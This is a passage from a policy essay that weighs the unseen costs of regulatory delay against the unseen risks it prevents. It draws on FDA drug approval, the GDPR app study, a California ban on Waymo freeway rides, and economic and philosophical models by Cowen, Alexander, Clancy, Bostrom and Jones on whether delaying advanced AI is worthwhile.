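Requiring approval has unseen benefits too. Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the application. If she had approved it, another 10,000 to 19,000 people might have suffered, according to estimates Gieringer gives, and none of the people she protected can be identified either.

It is unclear how much credit the 1962 law deserves, since Kelsey was using powers from 1938. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes writers who argue that the law would have done little to prevent the first disaster and caused a second, larger one by keeping good drugs from patients. Gieringer adds that Kelsey was lucky. Of 22 later animal experiments with thalidomide, 13 failed to reveal the danger, so more laboratory work might well have made the drug look safe.

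Faster review can also harm patients. In 1982 the makers of Oraflex, an arthritis drug that the FDA had put on its new fast track, withdrew it after more than seventy deaths in Britain and the United States. Gieringer compares such accidents with his estimate that a one-year delay in all new drugs leads to 37,000 to 76,000 American deaths a decade. That estimate depends on his "best guess" at how much of the fall in death rates since 1950 was due to drugs, but it could be several times too high and still far exceed the Oraflex deaths. Better evidence comes from the reforms of 1992, which sped up FDA reviews. Mulligan reports that Tomas Philipson and colleagues found large gains to patients and drug companies with little loss of safety. These comparisons support quicker decisions within a system that still requires trials, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen without trials.

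Trials also produce knowledge, which is harder to value. James Jondrow estimated in 1972 that requiring proof of effectiveness benefited consumers by more than the extra testing cost. But he left out the cost of delay, and Peltzman, who included it, reached the opposite conclusion. Gieringer concedes that careful review may give people more confidence in a drug, so that more of them take it once it is on sale. The critics' own numbers also depend on knowledge from trials, since nobody could have said how many lives timolol would save without a trial of it.

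Gieringer would let companies sell any drug with a proper warning and leave patients to decide. But somebody has to find out what the warning should say, which is why Sachs would put the burden of proof on the company. However, Congress's auditors found that more than half of the drugs introduced between 1976 and 1985 had side effects that were discovered only after approval. That fits Wildavsky's view that much of what matters is discovered only through use.

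### The missing apps

Software is closer to AI than drugs are, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let economists look for products that never appeared. The law, which took effect in May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data. App developers had to pay for legal advice, security and record-keeping while earning less from targeted advertising. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

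The disappearances mattered little to users, because the apps that left had only about 3% of total usage. The loss from apps that never arrived depends on how popular they would have been. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, higher costs would deter mainly the unpopular ones and the loss would be small. Janßen and colleagues tested this by following each quarter's new apps as they aged. After the law, the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of all new apps, and total usage of each quarter's new apps fell by 45% relative to the size of the market. This suggests that developers had been poor at predicting which apps would succeed, and that the missing apps would have been almost as popular as the ones that appeared.

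From this they estimate that consumers eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps. The loss drops to 17.5% if developers can predict, even slightly, which apps will succeed, and to about 13% if apps are much closer substitutes for one another than the main estimate assumes. The 32% applies to a distant future when every app dates from after the law, and consumers had not lost that much by 2019.

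The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group unaffected by the law. Janßen and colleagues had hoped to compare European apps with others, but the law applies to anyone who handles Europeans' data, and apps from India or Japan disappeared at similar rates. They could only compare the periods before and after the law took effect, and other things changed in 2018. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google was removing old, copied and low-quality apps at the time. On one day in March, about two months before the law took effect, Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps. The number of apps in Apple's store, which had always removed neglected apps, did not drop comparably.

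This objection is strong against the count of departures but weaker against the fall in new apps, which also happened in Apple's store. New apps could still have been declining on both platforms for some shared reason unrelated to privacy. Some of the best evidence that the law played a part is a survey of 650 German developers, in which one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. GDPR probably prevented many new apps, but fewer than half of them.

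Janßen and colleagues estimate the loss at $28.74 per user a year, though they distrust their conversion into dollars. They compare it with a privacy gain of $1.13 to $11.25. The average app asked for 1.42 sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, before the law and 1.32 after it. They calculated the gain by multiplying that reduction by 45 apps per person and by $0.25 to $2.50 per permission, values that come from earlier studies.

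That is a narrow measure of privacy. It leaves out the rights to see, correct and erase one's data, the duty to keep it secure, and every benefit outside phone apps. It also leaves out what happens to data after an app has permission to collect it, which is where much of the harm would occur. Legislators presumably wanted some of the departures, since apps that asked for sensitive permissions were nearly twice as likely to leave in the quarter after the law took effect. The estimate of the loss also has problems. If apps are worth less than 28% of what the model assumes, there were too many of them before GDPR, and some of the money developers spent on making more was wasted.

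### A million miles not driven

Driverless cars are the clearest case in AI because they already carry passengers and people know how to count crashes. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported in November that California had nevertheless barred the cars from freeways on the 11th of that month. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

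The comparison is with a human driver covering the same miles, so converting the 82% reduction into a number of crashes requires knowing how often human drivers crash. Suppose, for illustration, that they have four injury crashes per million miles on the city streets where Waymo operates. Waymo's cars would then have 0.72, and each million miles that passengers travel with a human driver instead would cause about 3.3 extra injury crashes. If human drivers had two injury crashes per million miles, the difference would be about 1.6.

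Neither figure applies directly to freeways. Waymo's record comes mostly from city streets, where many crashes happen at junctions or involve pedestrians and cyclists. Freeways have few junctions, pedestrians or cyclists, so there are fewer crashes per mile to prevent, although they happen at higher speed. If human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles, even a perfect car could prevent only one in that distance. Waymo's cars might also do worse on freeways than in town. An average over 270 million miles is weak evidence of how they behave in an unusual situation such as a closed carriageway, where these cars failed.

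The ban's effect also depends on what passengers do instead. Some will take a car with a human driver, and those are the miles to count. Others will stay in a Waymo that takes a longer route on city streets, and a few will take the train. Waymo responded to the ban by pausing driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. If it would have paused them in California anyway, the ban itself made almost no difference for as long as that pause would have lasted.

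Assuming, as above, one freeway injury crash per million miles and the full 82% reduction, keeping Waymo off 5 million freeway miles would mean about four more injury crashes. A short ban could be justified if it led the company to fix a fault that might have killed a road crew, but continuing the ban long after the repair would be much harder to defend.

### General AI laws

No one has a comparable figure for laws that cover AI in general. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against such laws in 2025 because of their cost. But the dispute over GDPR shows that a cost estimate settles little without an estimate of the value of what the law protects. An April 2026 Brookings review found mixed evidence on the effects of European rules, but more consistent evidence that uncertainty about regulation deters investment.

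Critics of precaution can use that second finding, since a thousand pending state bills make it hard for a start-up to know what it will have to do. But a strict rule can still be predictable. An investor can plan around one that is clear and likely to last more easily than around improvised controls like those on Fable. The evidence on investment therefore supports Ball's call for a settled law at least as well as it supports Thierer's preference for fewer rules.

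## Do unseen risks count against the argument as well?

A catastrophe that hasn't happened is as unseen as an invention that nobody made. If a legislator must count the shoes that Goodfellow never bought, he must also count the disaster that a safety law would prevent. Bastiat included delayed evils among the unseen. So a critic of precaution can't treat missing products as real losses and dismiss possible disasters as speculation, because nobody has observed either and both can only be estimated.

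There is better evidence about the losses from delay than about the risk of human extinction. Economists can estimate those losses by studying earlier drugs and apps. Human extinction has never happened, so estimates of its risk depend on argument and expert opinion.

The rebuttal also applies to ordinary harms from AI already in use. Suppose a program that screens job applications wrongly rejects 1% of applicants. Out of a million applicants, that is 10,000 people, who get the same email as everyone else who was rejected. Like the patients in Tabarrok's invisible graveyard, they don't know they were harmed. Thierer would leave such harms largely to the courts, but people can't sue over an injury they don't know about. Audits could find these harms, but he wants Congress to stop states from requiring them. An honest audit would also have to count the applicants whom the program helped and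 a prejudiced manager would have rejected, since they don't know they were helped either.

### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

Tyler Cowen's case for going ahead with AI doesn't require a low estimate of the danger. In his March 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he argued that nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology. The first printers, for example, didn't know they were preparing the way for the scientific revolution, or for Lenin. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, in which every specific future is unlikely, including extinction. He also distrusts gloomy forecasts because it is much easier to describe destruction than to explain how a transformed society would hold together, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

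Cowen rejects the objection that nobody should board a plane without knowing whether it can land, because he thinks staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that Americans have spent most of their lives in an unusual calm, with their country dominant and technology changing slowly, and that the calm is ending whatever they do about AI. Since he expects upheaval either way, he would rather have the benefits of AI, which he thinks will be immense and will include help with other existential risks. He also wants America to stay ahead of China, and sees no prospect of an international agreement. He concludes that "we should take the plunge," though he supports research on making AI safer and has funded some.

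Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Our inability to predict what it would do wouldn't reassure anyone.

Alexander then looks for a better version of Cowen's argument, but finds a problem with each of the three he considers. Cowen might mean that inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the risk from a new one must be low. Alexander answers that one could equally compare AI to the arrival of a more intelligent human species, which he says has happened about a dozen times and ended badly for the older species each time. The second version is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, but anyone can make it look less likely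 by thinking up more futures. The third is that extinction should count as impossible until someone proves otherwise. Alexander says doctors made this mistake when they took the lack of studies on whether the new coronavirus spread between people as a sign that it didn't.

Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33% and asks Cowen for a number. His own rule for complete ignorance is to give any statement a probability of 50%. But the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, a problem he has just pointed out in Cowen's reasoning. "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will kill no one" would each get 50%, which leaves nothing for the outcomes in between.

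Cowen's best defence is his point, which Alexander doesn't quote, that there is no calm to preserve. If American companies stop, disease, nuclear weapons and Chinese laboratories will all still be there, so anyone who wants a pause has to show that the world would be safer with one than without one. I think this argument holds up against Alexander's starship example, because the example doesn't include the option of slowing the ship down and leaving some other danger in place as a result.

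The same comparison applies to Cowen's argument. If no one can predict even the medium-term results of AI, then no one can predict that it will prolong American dominance or reduce other risks. The end of the calm also leaves options between plunging ahead and stopping. A company could test a model for three more months before releasing it, and the world would be no less turbulent but possibly a little safer.

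### "Kelly Bets on Civilization"

In "Kelly Bets on Civilization", another essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts much of the case against overcautious rules for ordinary technology. He agrees, for instance, that reviews meant to prevent harmful building have made housing unaffordable. He calls technology "a great bet", but says a sensible gambler never stakes everything on one bet, however good.

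The title refers to the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. Suppose a casino offers a fair coin flip that triples the stake on heads and takes it on tails. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average. A gambler who starts with $100 and stakes everything ten times in a row goes broke in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. In the remaining case she leaves with $5.9 million, which raises the average result to about $5,800. Kelly's formula would have her stake a quarter of her money each time, so she can keep playing after a loss. Alexander thinks that most technologies are like these smaller stakes because their failures are limited, but that "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%."

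Several readers objected that Kelly's formula maximises expected benefit only if each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the gambler. If every extra dollar is worth as much as the last, she should stake everything each time. So the formula can't show that a gamble with civilisation is wrong without an assumption about how much better a richer world would be. That assumption also matters most in Jones's model below.

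Another reader pointed out that AI research consists of many projects, so developers can see how one turns out before betting more on the next. That is a good argument for releasing AI in stages, if an early failure would be small enough to learn from. Yet another reader argued that refusing a technology altogether is the real all-or-nothing bet. This is true of a permanent ban but not of a delay, which people can end when they learn more.

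### What a year's delay has to buy

The economist Matt Clancy has put a price on progress. Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, supposes that American income per person grows by 2.1% for one year instead of the usual 2%, and then returns to 2%. The calculation has two parts:

- **Income.** An extra 0.1% of $90,000 is $90 per person. People keep that lead in later years, so over 25 more years of work, 340 million Americans gain $765 billion.
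- **Health.** Life expectancy normally rises by about 0.1 years each year. Progress that is 5% faster adds another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. At $282,000 for a year of life, that is worth $479 billion.

The total is about $1.2 trillion. Clancy gets the same figure from a fuller model. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) reports that this model follows incomes over 300 years and measures the gain as cash paid out today.

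The AI policy researcher Séb Krier has used Clancy's estimate to argue against slowing AI. The estimate shows why a small delay to a widely useful technology can forfeit large benefits, but Clancy assumes that the extra progress is good and broadly shared, and he includes no chance of disaster. His *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does weigh the benefits of science against the danger that it helps someone to engineer a pandemic. The returns were strongly positive if he left out the possibility that civilisation ends. Once he included it, the answer depended on whose forecasts he used and how much he valued the distant future.

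The same can be done roughly for AI by working out the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that would justify a delay:

break-even risk reduction = cost of the delay ÷ loss from the catastrophe

Clancy's $1.2 trillion is the value of a twentieth of a year's progress, so by simple scaling a full year's is worth about $24 trillion. For the loss, one can use the value of about $10 million per life that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives as typical for the United States. For 340 million Americans that comes to $3,400 trillion. The result depends heavily on how much progress a year without new AI would cost:

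| What the delay costs | Value | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a year's normal progress | $2.4 trillion | 0.07 percentage points |
| A full year's normal progress | $24 trillion | 0.7 percentage points |
| Ten years' progress, which AI would have packed into one | $240 trillion | 7 percentage points |

The middle figure happens to match the one Barnett reached by counting a year's deaths. If a year's delay cut the risk from 10% to 9%, it would be worth $34 trillion, more than it would cost. A cut to 9.5% would be worth only $17 trillion, which is less than the delay would cost.

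The case for delay depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk, rather than on how large the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks a pause would change nothing should oppose the pause, while someone who puts it at 2% and thinks a year's work during the pause would halve it should be in favour. A delay that gives a more reckless developer the lead makes things worse.

### Counting future generations

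The sum above leaves out everyone not yet born. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), includes them and begins with an opportunity cost far larger than any of Thierer's. If people could eventually settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives even on a cautious estimate, which looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

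Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a one-year delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future's potential value, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about one part in a billion.

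This depends on adding up welfare across all possible people and not discounting the future steeply. Many people reject the first step because it gives almost no weight to the eight billion people now alive. Accepting it doesn't settle AI policy either. Nobody can measure a change in risk of one in a billion, so the losses from delay no longer affect the answer, which depends only on whether a particular delay makes catastrophe more or less likely.

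Bostrom noted in 2003 that the result changes for someone who cares mainly about people who already exist, because those people need the new technology to arrive before they die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out this case for AI that far exceeds human ability, and compares developing such AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

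(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The 1,400 years do most of the work. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

A choice between now and never also leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer. When Bostrom adds this option, the best delay depends on how quickly safety improves. If the risk starts at 50%, his formula gives a delay of about nine years when the risk falls by a tenth each year, and about four years when it halves each year. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, the best choice is to launch at once, because people would die during the wait while the launch became only slightly safer.

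The model exaggerates the harm of a short wait. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 years left to live. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people who die in a given year are old. Under his assumption, a year's wait must cut an initial risk of 10% by about 2.2 percentage points to break even, compared with about 0.6 points at the actual death rate.

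In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once developers have the finished system to study. On that assumption, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This gives some support to testing before release, though he warns that a badly designed pause could drive work underground, shift it to the military or become permanent. He doesn't present the paper as a case for any particular policy.

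On these assumptions, the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy. But people also care about their children and about humanity's survival, which the model leaves out. Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### How much is a richer world worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

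value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption ≤ growth rate ÷ yearly risk

A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is roughly 6. The right side is 10, so AI is worth using for now. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and the left side eventually reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is only 5, and society should stop using AI immediately.

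How long it takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, growing 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being approaches a ceiling, which Jones thinks is more plausible, society should stop after at most four and a half years, with an extinction risk of at most 4%.

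Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk when society adopts AI. It gives the highest risk worth taking, compared with a world that never adopts AI and grows at 2% a year. Jones measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value with a number, γ:

| | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost no ceiling) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
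| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people who already have plenty gain little from more wealth. But in Jones's model, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy to 200 years and raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. Critics who want to justify a large gamble on AI therefore have a stronger case if they appeal to cures rather than wealth, but they need evidence that AI will deliver those cures.

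Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk in Jones's model if AI only makes people richer. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, which seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. This is because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so every later generation loses the longer lives if society refuses. If society could wait and adopt a safer version, later generations could have longer lives at a lower risk. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk is still falling. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to allow for pauses. After a correction in August 2025, its results show that some pause is worthwhile in cases where the original code had shown none.

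Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. An individual faces the same risk in both cases, but the difference matters greatly to anyone who cares whether humanity continues. Jones notes that this could justify more caution than his figures suggest.

### Precaution on both sides

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, used this two-sided accounting to criticize the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that the strong version gives no guidance because every option carries risks. Closing nuclear plants may mean burning more coal. If possible serious harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both releasing an AI model and delaying its release. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

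The version Sachs defends avoids this contradiction, because only the developer bears the burden of proof. But someone still has to justify putting the burden there, and that justification has to consider the deaths a delay would cause.

Sunstein kept a narrower form of precaution for catastrophic risks, and has argued that it can be worth giving something up to avoid irreversible harm while people are still learning. When a mistake can't be undone, society can't try something and then correct it, so waiting preserves a choice that going ahead would destroy. Jones cites a 2023 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman with a similar result, that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are partly irreversible. Wildavsky's trial and error also depends on people surviving the error and still being able to correct it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article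 in the UCLA Law Review, describes a long-recognised tension between the conditions that help society to understand a new technology and those that help to control it.

Delay also does irreversible harm when patients die waiting for a cure. Officials can respond to those deaths by speeding up later decisions, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction. A permanent ban, however, would remove the choice that waiting is supposed to preserve. Irreversibility therefore supports a delay only while people are using it to learn something or to make the system safer. If a regulator holds back a dangerous model for a year and nobody tests or improves it, patients will have waited a year for a model that is just as dangerous.
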